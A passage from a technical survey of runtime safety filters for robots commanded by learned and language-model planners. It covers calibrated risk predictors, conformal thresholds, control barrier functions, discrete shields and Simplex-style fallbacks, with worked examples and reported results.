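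Both systems rank the candidates and carry out the best one even if all of them are bad, so neither is a safety gate. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and state that their results are not certified collision avoidance. VeriSpace's scores also measure safety only indirectly, because in its training data the movement closer to a recorded demonstration counts as the better of two, regardless of whether the other would have hurt anyone.

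Other systems can reject a movement. *WAtcher* (2026) predicts future images and estimates a risk for each of 16 upcoming motor commands and for the movement as a whole. The highest of these 17 risks determines whether the robot may start the movement. *Pre-VLA* (2026) checks each proposed movement before the robot executes it or, to save time, before a world model predicts its result.

### A calibrated predictor with a separate shield

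The system in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) ranks actions with a learned predictor, enforces fixed limits on them and reports whether the predicted risks are accurate as probabilities. Zhong, Liu and Wang surveyed fifteen earlier systems, including DreamAvoid and VeriSpace, and found none that did all three.

For each of 16 candidate movements, a world model predicts the latent state up to two seconds ahead. Further networks estimate progress and the probabilities of a collision, of getting stuck and of failing the task, along with the uncertainty of these estimates. A shield that contains no learned parts then applies eight checks:

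- collisions along the whole movement, with a margin for sensor noise
- joint positions
- speed and acceleration
- stability
- slopes and steps
- whether the robot can still stop safely afterwards
- collisions between the robot's own parts
- forbidden areas

The robot executes the best-scoring candidate that passes every check. If none passes, it stops and tries to recover. A wrong prediction can therefore make the robot choose a poor movement, but not one that fails a check.

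Zhong and colleagues tested the parts separately in simulation, with 600 episodes for each configuration:

| Configuration | Task success | Collisions | Robot got stuck | Actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 16% |
| Predictor only | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Both | 62% | 3% | 9% | 14% |

The shield accounts for most of the reduction in collisions. Adding the predictor mainly helped the robot finish its tasks, and the drop in collisions from 4% to 3% could be due to chance. The 3-point gain in success from adding the shield to the predictor could also be due to chance, as Zhong and colleagues point out. The last column does not separate safe actions from dangerous ones, so it is not a false-block rate.

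The predictor's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning about 70% of the movements with a predicted collision risk of 70% collided. Adding a calibration term to training cut the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 14 percentage points to 4. The predictor ranked movements by risk about equally well with and without this term, so a good ranking does not guarantee accurate probabilities.

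The paper's main safety figure is harder to interpret. The predictor missed 14% of collisions, compared with 21% for a simpler one that used the same kind of image features. Zhong and colleagues set each method's threshold to catch 90% of collisions on one set of data, then measured misses on another. If the two sets were alike, every method should have missed about 10%, but random scores missed 88%. The paper attributes this gap to the use of separate data, but that cannot easily explain such a large difference.

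The guarantee covers only what the shield's model of the robot and room contains. Zhong and colleagues list transparent obstacles, unmodelled payloads and people who step into the path after the check as exceptions. None of the eight checks calculates the torque a load requires, so the guarantee doesn't cover the pan of water either.

### Carrying uncertainty into the verdict

A verifier can use a range for the pan's mass instead of a single value. If the pan weighs 2.5 kg empty and holds up to two litres of water, the torque lies between 19.6 and 35.3 N·m. The limit of 25 N·m falls inside this range, so the verifier should return "unknown". The robot could then look into the pan or ask. It could also weigh the pan by lifting it slightly at 0.4 m from the joint, where even a full pan needs only 17.7 N·m.

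Friction works similarly. Two fingers that each press on the handle with force $N$ can hold a weight of up to $2\mu N$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, if the pan does not twist. At 30 N per finger, the gripper can hold the empty pan when $\mu$ is 0.5 but drops it when grease lowers $\mu$ to 0.3. A verifier can require the grip to work at the lowest plausible value of $\mu$. Or it can run the simulation many times with randomly drawn values for mass and friction and count the failures. If 30 of 1,000 runs end in a spill, the estimated risk is 3%, which is reliable only if the drawn values resemble those in real kitchens.

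A cautious verifier treats any space that the cameras have not observed as occupied, in case it hides an object. This prevents the arm from reaching blindly behind a cupboard door, but it also blocks many safe movements. Applying the same caution to people would forbid almost every plan, because a child who walks at one metre per second could be anywhere within four metres after four seconds, which covers most kitchens. A verifier can instead approve the plan for a short time and leave later changes to the shield.

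### Choosing a threshold by conformal calibration

A learned risk score may rank cases well and still not provide a usable threshold. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a monitor on a robot model's internal activity. In failed runs with a partly covered camera image, the monitor scored a moment shortly before the failure higher than an earlier moment about 97% of the time. With normal images, it still raised 3.32 warnings per run. A robot that stopped at every warning would get little done, although some warnings may have been justified, since the robot failed 43 of 100 runs with normal images.

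Conformal calibration derives the threshold from recorded examples. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, apply it to a filter that refuses actions with high risk scores:

1. Collect $n$ unsafe actions that played no part in training the filter, and compute their scores.
2. Choose $\delta$, the acceptable probability that the filter accepts an unsafe action.
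3. Calculate $k = \lfloor \delta(n+1) \rfloor$, which rounds down to a whole number.
4. Set the threshold $\tau$ to the $k$-th lowest score, and refuse any action that scores $\tau$ or more.

For a new unsafe action with score $s_{n+1}$, this gives

$$P(s_{n+1} < \tau) \leq \delta$$

The new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$ scores, so the chance that it lies below the $k$-th lowest recorded score is at most $k/(n+1)$. With 50 recorded spills and $\delta$ = 12%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score. A bound of 1% requires at least 99 recorded unsafe actions, which is a lot to collect if each one is a real spill.

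The bound holds only if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning their order makes no difference to their joint probability. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this condition, but recordings from one kitchen and later cases from another generally do not. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) adds that successive robot measurements are correlated, and that wear, sensor drift and changes in how people operate the robot alter the data over time. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that adapts to its recent prediction errors. The filter was safer than existing methods in tests but has no formal guarantee.

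The bound is also an average over possible calibration sets and new cases, so it does not guarantee the same error rate in every home. Retrying can further increase the risk of accepting an unsafe movement. If a planner submits eight unsafe movements and the filter has an independent 5% chance of accepting each, the chance that at least one gets through is about 34%.

The calibration examples determine which errors the bound covers. Mootz and colleagues use unsafe actions, so their bound limits false accepts. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) use only successful or normal runs, which limits false alarms but not missed failures. Researchers also choose the error level. *Foresight* (2026), a failure detector based on a world model, uses levels from 2% to 20% on different simulated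 benchmarks and 10% on a real robot.

A robot can also use calibration to decide when to ask for help. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* describes KnowNo, a planner in which a language model scores several possible next actions. The robot acts if exactly one score exceeds the calibrated threshold and otherwise asks the user to choose.

### When the sensors do not reveal the hazard

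Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a physical version of the unseen-water problem. A robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. One world model used only a camera, and another also used a touch sensor in the gripper. Before calibration, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill.

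The researchers then calibrated both models on 50 recorded spills, with a target false-accept rate of 12%, and ran 50 trials with each kind of bottle:

| Sensors | Full bottles spilled | Empty bottles wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 82% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 40% |

Calibration kept the number of spills that both models let through close to the intended number. The camera-only model stayed near that number by blocking nearly everything, because it could not tell a full bottle from an empty one. The touch sensor gave the other model some of this missing information.

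Mootz and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and consider a filter that makes one decision per cell. If a cell contains both safe and unsafe examples, the filter can reject the unsafe ones only by rejecting the safe ones too. The lowest false-block rate at which the filter can reject every unsafe example in the data is therefore the share of safe examples that fall in mixed cells. A filter that makes finer distinctions can do better, but no filter can separate two cases that have identical latent states and actions.

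Some of the missing information may be in the camera image, where better training can recover it. In a visual navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels. With all three calibrated to the same error level, a separate network trained only on those labels rejected the fewest safe actions, though such a network still cannot recover information that the sensors did not record.

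Temperature is a partial exception. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before the wax overheated. With an ordinary camera and a model trained without infrared images, the robot failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. It lifted the pan every time with an infrared camera, or with an ordinary camera and a model trained to predict infrared images. That last model had learned that lifting prevents overheating but still could not measure the temperature, so the robot lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures.

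## Correcting unsafe commands while the robot moves

If a child walks into the kitchen after the plan has passed every check, the shield has to correct the robot's motor commands. A camera can show the child, though it may not show how full a pan is.

### The safe set and the barrier condition

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define the safe set with a function $h$ of the robot's state $x$, which typically contains positions and speeds:

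$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : h(x) \geq 0\}$$

The safe set is forward invariant if a robot that starts inside it never leaves. The set must therefore exclude any state from which a collision is unavoidable, even if the robot hasn't hit anything yet. An arm that is 10 cm from a wall and moving too fast to stop, for example, is outside the safe set.

A theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s implies that a set with a smooth boundary is forward invariant exactly when $h$ never falls at that boundary. A shield that applied only this rule could let the robot rush up to the boundary and then demand an instant stop. A control barrier function makes the robot slow down earlier. The function $h$ qualifies if, in every state, the robot has at least one available command $u$ that satisfies

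$$\dot{h}(x,u) \geq -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under the command, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The simplest choice is $\alpha(h) = kh$, where $k$ is a constant called the gain. The robot may then approach the boundary quickly when far away but only slowly when close.

Many commands may satisfy the condition. The shield picks the one closest to the planner's:

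$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u} \|u - u_{\text{planner}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \geq -\alpha(h(x))$$

For a large class of robots, the condition is linear in $u$, so this problem is a quadratic program that a computer can solve in milliseconds or less. A command that already satisfies the condition passes unchanged. If noise pushes the robot slightly outside the set, $h$ becomes negative and the condition forces $h$ to rise, which brings the robot back.

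Suppose a robot is 1.5 m from a person who is standing still, and it must stay at least 1.0 m away. Let $h$ be the distance minus 1.0 m, so $h$ is 0.5 m. If the robot approaches at speed $v$, then $\dot{h} = -v$. With a gain of 1 per second, the condition becomes

$$-v \geq -1 \times 0.5, \quad \text{so} \quad v \leq 0.5 \text{ m/s}$$

If the planner requests 1.0 m/s, the shield cuts it to 0.5 m/s. At a distance of 1.2 m the limit is 0.2 m/s, and the robot keeps slowing without reaching 1.0 m. A request for 0.3 m/s at the starting distance would pass unchanged.

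With a higher gain, the shield interferes less but requires harder braking. With a gain of 4 per second, the robot could continue at 1.0 m/s until it was 1.25 m away, and would then have to brake at 4 m/s². If its motors can brake at only 2 m/s², the robot cannot follow the shield's command. With a very low gain, the robot would move very slowly whenever anyone was nearby.

### Braking and people who move

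The example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) criticises safety claims that rely on this kind of simplification. A robot moving at speed $v$ with maximum deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, so the safe set must depend on speed as well as position.

Kim calls a function a "candidate" if it is based only on geometry. It becomes a barrier function once someone proves that every state in the claimed safe set has a permitted command within the motors' real limits. Without this proof the guarantee is circular, because it means only that the robot is safe if a safe command exists. Successful trials cannot replace the proof, because a robot may still fail after a million successful runs.

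The robot also travels some distance before it starts to brake. At 1.0 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 s and braking of 2 m/s², it needs

$$1.0 \times 0.1 + \frac{1.0^2}{2 \times 2} = 0.35 \text{ m}$$

This takes 0.6 s in total. A person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 0.96 m in that time, so the person and the robot must be at least 1.31 m apart when the danger arises. The 1.6 m/s figure is the walking speed in ISO 13855, and a running child may be faster. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) explains that engineers use this figure when the system does not measure the person's speed.

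ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work near people, defines the protective separation distance as the gap required between the robot and a person. This distance includes margins for errors in their measured positions and for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before a sensor detects it. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates a minimum distance of about 0.8 m for a small arm moving at 0.5 m/s.

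*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives a separation distance of only 0.236 m for an arm that moves at up to 5 m/s and stops within 0.1 s and 5 cm. This distance doesn't yet allow for the person's position error and reach. The stopping figures also seem too optimistic, because an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 s travels 25 cm. Still, *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that let a robot keep working about 0.2 m from someone by calculating every position the robot and the person could reach, if sensors measure the person's pose continuously.

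*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) describes how the same calculation can give a speed limit for the current distance. With the numbers above and no margins, a robot 1.0 m from an approaching person may move at up to about 0.77 m/s. The specification has a second mode that allows contact but limits its force and pressure. That mode would not make a hot pan safe, since even a gentle touch can burn.

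A moving person also changes the barrier condition. If the person in the first example walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, $h$ falls even while the robot stands still. The condition becomes $-v - 1.6 \geq -0.5$, so the robot has to retreat at at least 1.1 m/s. A robot with a counter behind it can't do this. The separation rule in ISO/TS 15066 is easier to meet because it requires only that the robot stop before the person can reach it.

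### Alternatives to barrier functions

Other shields use different information and offer different kinds of guarantee:

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees if its assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | Equations of motion, the measured state, and a function that has passed Kim's test | The robot stays in the chosen safe set |
| Reachability analysis | Equations of motion, a list of forbidden states, and few state variables | The robot stays in the largest possible safe set |
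| Predictive filter | A model of the motion, a safe state to end in, and an optimisation that stays solvable | The robot always has a safe way to continue |
| Discrete shield | Finite sets of actions and sensor readings, and rules in temporal logic | The rules hold for every sequence of readings that the model allows |
| Latent filter | Recorded images and actions, with examples of failure | No proof of safety, though calibration can bound an error rate |

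Reachability analysis works backwards from the forbidden states. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, give the equation as

$$V(s) = \min\{h(s), \max_a V(f(s,a))\}$$

In this method, $h$ is negative only in the forbidden states, and $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$. As in Tayal and Nambi's training method, $V(s)$ is the lowest value of $h$ that the robot will reach if it acts as well as possible, so a negative $V(s)$ means that the robot cannot avoid failure. For example, $V(s)$ is negative if a robot is 0.2 m from a wall, moving toward it at 1.0 m/s, and can brake at no more than 2 m/s², because it needs 0.25 m to stop. This calculation finds the safe set, whereas a barrier function requires the designer to supply one. But classical reachability methods work only for systems with few state variables, and an arm with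 seven joints already has fourteen, a position and a speed for each joint.

A predictive filter accepts a command only if it can find a sequence of later commands that keeps the robot safe, for example by bringing it to a stop. It must be able to find another such sequence at every later step, a requirement called recursive feasibility. Kim says designers frequently neglect this requirement. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Online Safety Critical Control* (2022) combines prediction with a barrier function. The method's guarantee holds only if the current command can influence how close the robot later comes to danger. *From Words to Safety* (2025) uses a predictive filter to enforce navigation rules that people state in ordinary language.

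Latent filters are for failures that are hard to describe in equations. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, 2025) applies reachability analysis inside a learned world model to prevent events such as spilling a bag's contents. The filter has two learned parts, which *AnySafe* (2025) describes as a value function that measures how close the robot is to inevitable failure and a policy that steers the robot away from it. Some filters hand control to this policy when a proposed action looks unsafe. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) instead uses the value function as a barrier function, so the filter can correct commands smoothly.

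Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy describe two kinds of blind spot in these filters. In an estimation gap, the robot cannot tell from its sensors whether a failure is already happening, as with the overheating wax. In a prediction gap, the robot can see the failure once it happens but cannot reliably predict it from earlier observations, as with the opaque bottle.

Most latent filters also enforce only the constraint they learned in training. *AnySafe* lets a user change the constraint while the robot is running, by supplying an image of what to avoid. Tabbara and colleagues trained a single filter that accepts constraints described in words. In pick-and-place, table wiping and block stacking experiments, the filter reduced violations and partly transferred to constraints outside its training data.

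### Turning "no water above a laptop" into a constraint

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, published a filter in 2025 that treats a cup of water differently from a dry sponge. It builds a 3D map of the scene from about 50 to 200 colour and depth images and labels each object. It then asks a language model, GPT-4o, three kinds of question about the object in the gripper. For a cup of water near a laptop, the answers are:

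```
spatial relation:   (laptop, above)
behaviour:          (laptop, caution)
pose:               constrained rotation
```

The software turns "above" into a forbidden region. It copies the laptop's 3D points, moves the copy up beyond the robot's reach, and fits a smooth shape around both sets of points, creating a column of forbidden space above the laptop. The barrier function is negative inside the column and positive outside it. The system builds similar regions for "under", "around" and nine other relations. If the robot holds a dry sponge, the model identifies no danger, so the software does not create the column.

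"Caution" makes the robot approach the column more slowly. In one demonstration, the researchers changed $\alpha(h)$ from $h^2$ to $h^2/4$, which cut the permitted rate of approach to a quarter at every distance. The pose answer adds a penalty for tilting the cup. The filter solves one quadratic program 45 times a second, combining these requirements with limits on collisions and joint movement.

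Brunke and colleagues had a person steer a real arm through three scenes and recorded how often the robot violated a constraint. Four of the eight combinations of scene and held object were:

| Scene and held object | No filter | Collision filter only | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, dry sponge | 11.1% of the time | 0% | 0% |
| Books, cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
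| Balloons and paper towel, lit candle | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |

The collision filter was enough for the sponge but hardly helped with the candle. The semantic filter also worked with learned policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove. In a small user study, the filter did not slow down people steering the robot, who completed 132 tasks an hour with it and 120 without it.

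The zeros show that the controller enforced its constraints, but the language model may still have missed some dangers, because the test counted only violations of constraints the system had generated. Brunke and colleagues checked the model separately on more than 50 reference constraints. When they asked about one relation at a time, it found 99% of the reference constraints, but 40% of the constraints it proposed were not in the reference set. Each extra constraint can make the controller block safe movements. They had also adjusted the prompt until the model did well on their validation data, so the 99% may not carry over to an unfamiliar kitchen.

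The limit on tilting is only a penalty, so the optimisation can allow more tilt to follow the planner more closely. Brunke and colleagues used a penalty to reduce the chance that the optimisation would have no solution. In the test, the median rotation speed was 75% lower with the penalty, but the proof does not cover spills from a tilted cup.

### Filters for vision-language-action models

A shield can also correct the movements of a vision-language-action model. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) presents AEGIS, a filter that works without retraining the model. A vision-language model reads the instruction and names the obstacle most likely to get in the way. A detector finds the obstacle in the image, a depth camera locates it in 3D, and the software fits an ellipsoid around it. A second ellipsoid surrounds the gripper. The barrier function measures the gap between the two ellipsoids, and solving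 for the corrected command takes 0.356 ms.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS with the model π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 32 scenes with obstacles. With AEGIS, the share of runs without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because knocked-over obstacles no longer hid the object the robot needed.

The method protects only the gripper, not the rest of the arm. The paper proves that the gripper never touches the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoid encloses all of it. The collisions in the other 31% of runs mean that these conditions often fail in practice. Hu and colleagues mainly blame misidentified or badly located obstacles, and a cleaning step that discards the farthest 20% of the obstacle's measured points. This step is meant to remove errors, but it can also remove part of the real object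 and make the obstacle look too small.

Averaging also obscures large differences between scenes. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports a comparison in which AEGIS avoided collisions in 32% of runs in one scene and in every run in two others, although the scenes came from the same group of tasks.

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extends the method with five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. It also follows the obstacle by tracking points on its surface from one camera image to the next. Agarwal compared the two filters in simulation under six conditions, five of which had a moving obstacle:

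| System | Runs with a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 65.6% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 35.7% | 62.6% | 44.9% |
| π0.5 with Agarwal's shield | 27.3% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

The reduction in collisions compared with AEGIS is statistically significant, but the difference in the last column is not. The test counts a run as a collision if the obstacle moves more than 1 mm, even if the robot does not touch it. Direct contact fell from 53.9% of runs without a filter to 13.2% with Agarwal's shield. On a small physical arm, the shield reduced contact from 11 of 16 runs to 3 of 16, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11.

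Agarwal also tested how many of the remaining collisions came from errors in perception. In the condition where the obstacle moved farthest, giving the shield exact knowledge of the obstacle's shape and motion reduced the collision rate from 22.4% to 18.4%. On still obstacles, the reduction was larger, from 25.2% to 14.4%. Better cameras alone would therefore leave more than half of the collisions in both tests. Other likely causes are the unprotected upper arm and elbow, and a simplified calculation of how the forearm moves when the gripper does.

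The obstacles in these simulations moved at 5 cm/s. The shield updates their position every 0.25 s, so they move just over 1 cm between updates. A person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 40 cm in that time.

Correcting the robot's movement can prevent the model from completing its task. Hu and colleagues found that AEGIS sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high ones, and the model could not complete the task from there. π0.5 also outputs several commands at a time and does not observe the shield's corrections until it produces the next batch. *LIBERO-Safety* describes a filter that corrects a whole batch together, so the arm can make a coherent detour. In a real-world trial, the filter steered the gripper around a bottle and the robot completed the task.

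### A shield for a language-commanded legged robot

Rodríguez and Sánchez, in *SafeTap*, presented a discrete shield for a four-legged robot at the KR conference in 2026. A person or a planning model gives an instruction such as "gallop forward quickly". A language model translates it into 17 bits that specify which feet touch the ground, the gait, one of 16 speed levels, and whether to turn, crouch or jump. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, nearest obstacle, wind, battery and any disturbance. The shield's rules connect the two:

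```
G (terrain = slippery -> speed <= 3)
G (slope > 8 -> gait != gallop)
G (battery < 2 -> !jump)
G (disturbance -> F (gait = walk))
```

Unlike the plan checkers described earlier, which test a finished list of steps against such rules, this shield has to choose an action without knowing how the terrain will change next. Before the robot starts, a program therefore treats the problem as a game in which the environment picks any sensor readings its own rules allow, such as a slope that changes by at most two levels per step, and the robot responds. If the robot can satisfy its rules for every allowed sequence of readings, the program produces a finite-state machine that does so. Otherwise it reports that no such shield exists.

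While the robot operates, the machine reads the current sensor values and the proposed action. If the rules allow the action, the machine passes it on; otherwise it substitutes a permitted one. On slippery ground, for instance, it may replace a fast gallop with a slower trot. It also tracks past behavior when a rule requires it, for example to slow the robot down after a period at high speed. A separate language model explains each correction to the user or the planning model.

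Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 480 simulated scenarios, each lasting 20 seconds, for each source of instructions. The figures are total rule violations:

| Source of the instructions | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 495 | 0 |
| A planning model | 560 | 0 |
| A planning model that receives explanations | 356 | 0 |

In longer runs, the explanations reduced the planner's repeated unsafe proposals by 59%. Odd commands such as "Let's dance like a kangaroo" led to no violations when the shield was active. The shield changed about 7% of the actions in that test, and the robot's average speed level fell from 10.95 to 7.08.

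The zero counts are expected, because the test counted violations of the rules that the machine enforces. They confirm that the software works as designed when a simulator supplies correct readings. A real robot has to detect a slippery floor with its sensors, possibly after a foot has slid. Real legs also cannot drop from speed level 12 to level 3 within one 20 ms step, and none of the example rules limits how quickly the speed may change. The rule about disturbances requires the robot to walk at some point afterwards but sets no deadline. Rodríguez and Sánchez describe the work as a first step and are preparing tests on a physical robot.

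The shield takes about 0.1 ms per step, which is plausible because it mostly looks up entries in a table. The paper also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 takes about 3.6 ms per translation. That is implausibly fast for a large language model, so the claim that the whole loop fits into 20 ms needs confirmation.

### A barrier-certified cage for a vision-language navigator

*Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture* (Kulkarni, Katragadda and colleagues, 2026) tests a barrier function on real walking robots. A vision-language model reads an instruction such as "Go out the door, turn left, and stop at the bike" and proposes turns of up to 45 degrees or moves of up to 75 cm. The system converts each proposal into a target position and, if that position has less than 30 cm of clearance, chooses another nearby.

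A motion planner then generates 200 possible movements over the next 2.5 seconds and improves them over ten rounds. The system approximates the robot's body with a few spheres and uses a map built from laser measurements to calculate the clearance $h_i$ between each sphere and the nearest obstacle. It accepts a movement only if every sphere satisfies

$$h_i(x_{k+1}) \geq 0.95\, h_i(x_k)$$

at every step of 0.05 s. The robot may therefore lose at most 5% of its clearance per step. With 0.5 m of clearance, that is 2.5 cm in 0.05 s, or 0.5 m/s, the same limit as in the example with a gain of 1 per second. The robot carries out the first command of the best accepted movement and then plans again. If no movement passes, it stands still.

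The researchers tested this system on a Unitree G1 humanoid against a version of the planner that penalised predicted collisions but had no barrier condition. The four navigation models were versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the specialised model NaVILA. In 20 runs in a small arena with a fixed obstacle, the barrier condition reduced the collision rate from 80% to zero. In another 20 runs, where an obstacle appeared suddenly after the robot started moving, it reduced the rate from 100% to zero. In a larger room, with 75 runs per version, the planner without the barrier condition collided in 33% of simple tasks and 50% of complex ones, while the version with it never collided. Both versions completed 75% of the tasks.

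In a final test, the robot collided in all 60 runs without the system and in none of the 60 runs with the whole system. This comparison is less informative because the researchers had also switched off the motion planner in the runs without the system, so nothing steered the robot around obstacles. Altogether, the humanoid made 175 runs with the barrier condition and did not collide, which is still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 1.7%.

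Avoiding collisions did not always help the robot reach its goal. In the first test, with Claude as the navigator and no barrier condition, the robot approached the right object in four of five runs, two of them after a collision. With the barrier condition, it had no collisions but never reached the object. Other models did better with the barrier, and the number of runs was small.

The Ghost Robotics Vision 60, a four-legged robot, collided in 20% of simple tasks and 8% of complex ones, down from 67% and 91%. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to the robot's older laser scanner, which had blind spots and missed thin wires, table edges and narrow poles.

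### What the guarantees assume about sensing and tracking

Each proof depends on what the system knows about its surroundings and on how closely the robot follows its commands, which engineers call tracking:

| System | What the proof covers | Sensing assumption | Tracking assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunke and colleagues | The gripper stays out of forbidden regions, and the arm avoids mapped obstacles | The objects stay where the map shows them, with correct labels and shapes | The joints move at exactly the commanded speeds |
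| AEGIS | The gripper avoids one obstacle | The obstacle is the right one and lies entirely within its ellipsoid | The gripper moves at exactly the commanded speed |
| Agarwal | The covered parts of the arm avoid one fixed obstacle | The shape and position are exact | Commands change continuously and the arm moves as modelled |
| SafeTap | The robot's actions obey the written rules | Every reading is correct and the environment stays within its modelled limits | The robot carries out each corrected action in the same step |
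| Kulkarni and colleagues | The robot avoids mapped obstacles | The map contains every obstacle and nothing moves | The body moves at exactly the commanded speed |

None of these systems meets all its assumptions in a kitchen with a moving child. Agarwal acknowledges this and treats the reduction in collisions as a measured result, not a guarantee. Before a proof could apply to moving hazards, Agarwal's shield would need limits on perception error, a condition that covers the time between updates, and a term for the obstacle's speed.

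The tracking assumptions matter most for heavy or fast robots. Kim points out that if a robot follows speed commands exactly, it can stop at any instant, and a simple rule against entering the forbidden region would also prevent collisions with fixed obstacles. A slow arm with good motor control nearly does this, but a proof for a walking robot or an arm swinging a full pan has to include braking.

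A shield also needs a fallback for when no command is permitted, such as when the robot must retreat but has a counter behind it. Kulkarni and colleagues' robot stands still, which maintains its distance from obstacles only if nothing else is moving. Agarwal's current version logs the problem and carries out the planner's original command, so the robot is unprotected whenever the shield cannot find a safe correction.

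## Proving the limits of safe motion and providing a fallback

When a shield cannot find a safe correction, another controller has to take over the robot. The Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s, combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that switches between them. *S3A* (2012) describes the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics. On a robot, the learned planner and its motion software serve as the high-performance controller, and the simple controller is the fallback.

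### Switching while the fallback can still recover

In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a state is recoverable if the fallback, starting from that state, keeps the system in recoverable states. The decision module has to switch to the fallback before the robot leaves the region made up of these states. Because the module runs only once per control cycle, designers commonly shrink the region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long a cycle lasts. For example, if a robot can approach a wall at up to 1.5 m/s and the module checks every 0.1 s, the margin for position is 15 cm.

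The decision module also returns control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains. This return usually needs a larger margin, because switching back right at the edge of the region might make the two controllers alternate many times a second.

Safe switching depends on how accurately engineers estimate the recoverable region. The fallback takes over too late if the estimate is too large, and interrupts safe work (a false block) if it is too small. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still identifies this as the main constraint on safe switching. Formulas worked out in advance take almost no computing time while the robot runs, but they restrict the robot more than necessary when their mathematical certificate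 covers only a small region.

The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating-system fault can crash the fallback or the decision module, and the safety guarantee is then lost. A later version of Simplex moves both to a separate chip. This separation matters for a robot whose computer also runs a large learned model, since a crash or memory shortage could otherwise disable the planner and its fallback together.

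### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this kind of protection runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the untrusted controller was a person, a student F-16 pilot who passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

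In 2017, the standards organisation ASTM International adopted the pattern in F3269, a standard practice for unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to verify by conventional means. A 2021 revision extended the practice to aircraft systems more generally. It allows a complex function to fly the aircraft as long as a simpler, assured monitor can detect unsafe behaviour and switch to a recovery function.

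The main advantage is that the proof does not depend on how the complex controller works. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change that controller, so a manufacturer could update a learned planner every month and keep the same proof. They also warn that engineers using runtime assurance still need some confidence in the complex controller. A robot whose planner constantly triggers the fallback would be of little use.

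### Proving an envelope for a braking robot

To prove that a control envelope is safe, engineers first model the robot as a hybrid system, which combines the controller's separate decisions with the continuous motion between them. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, use the example of a train that must stop before the end of its permitted track. The same model fits a wheeled robot that must stop before the top of a staircase. In the version below, `d` is the distance to the stairs, `v` is the speed, `A` and `B` are the rates of acceleration and braking, and `T` is the longest time between two decisions:

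```
ASSUME   A > 0,  B > 0,  T > 0,  v >= 0
         d > v²/2B

REPEAT   choose one:
           accelerate at A,
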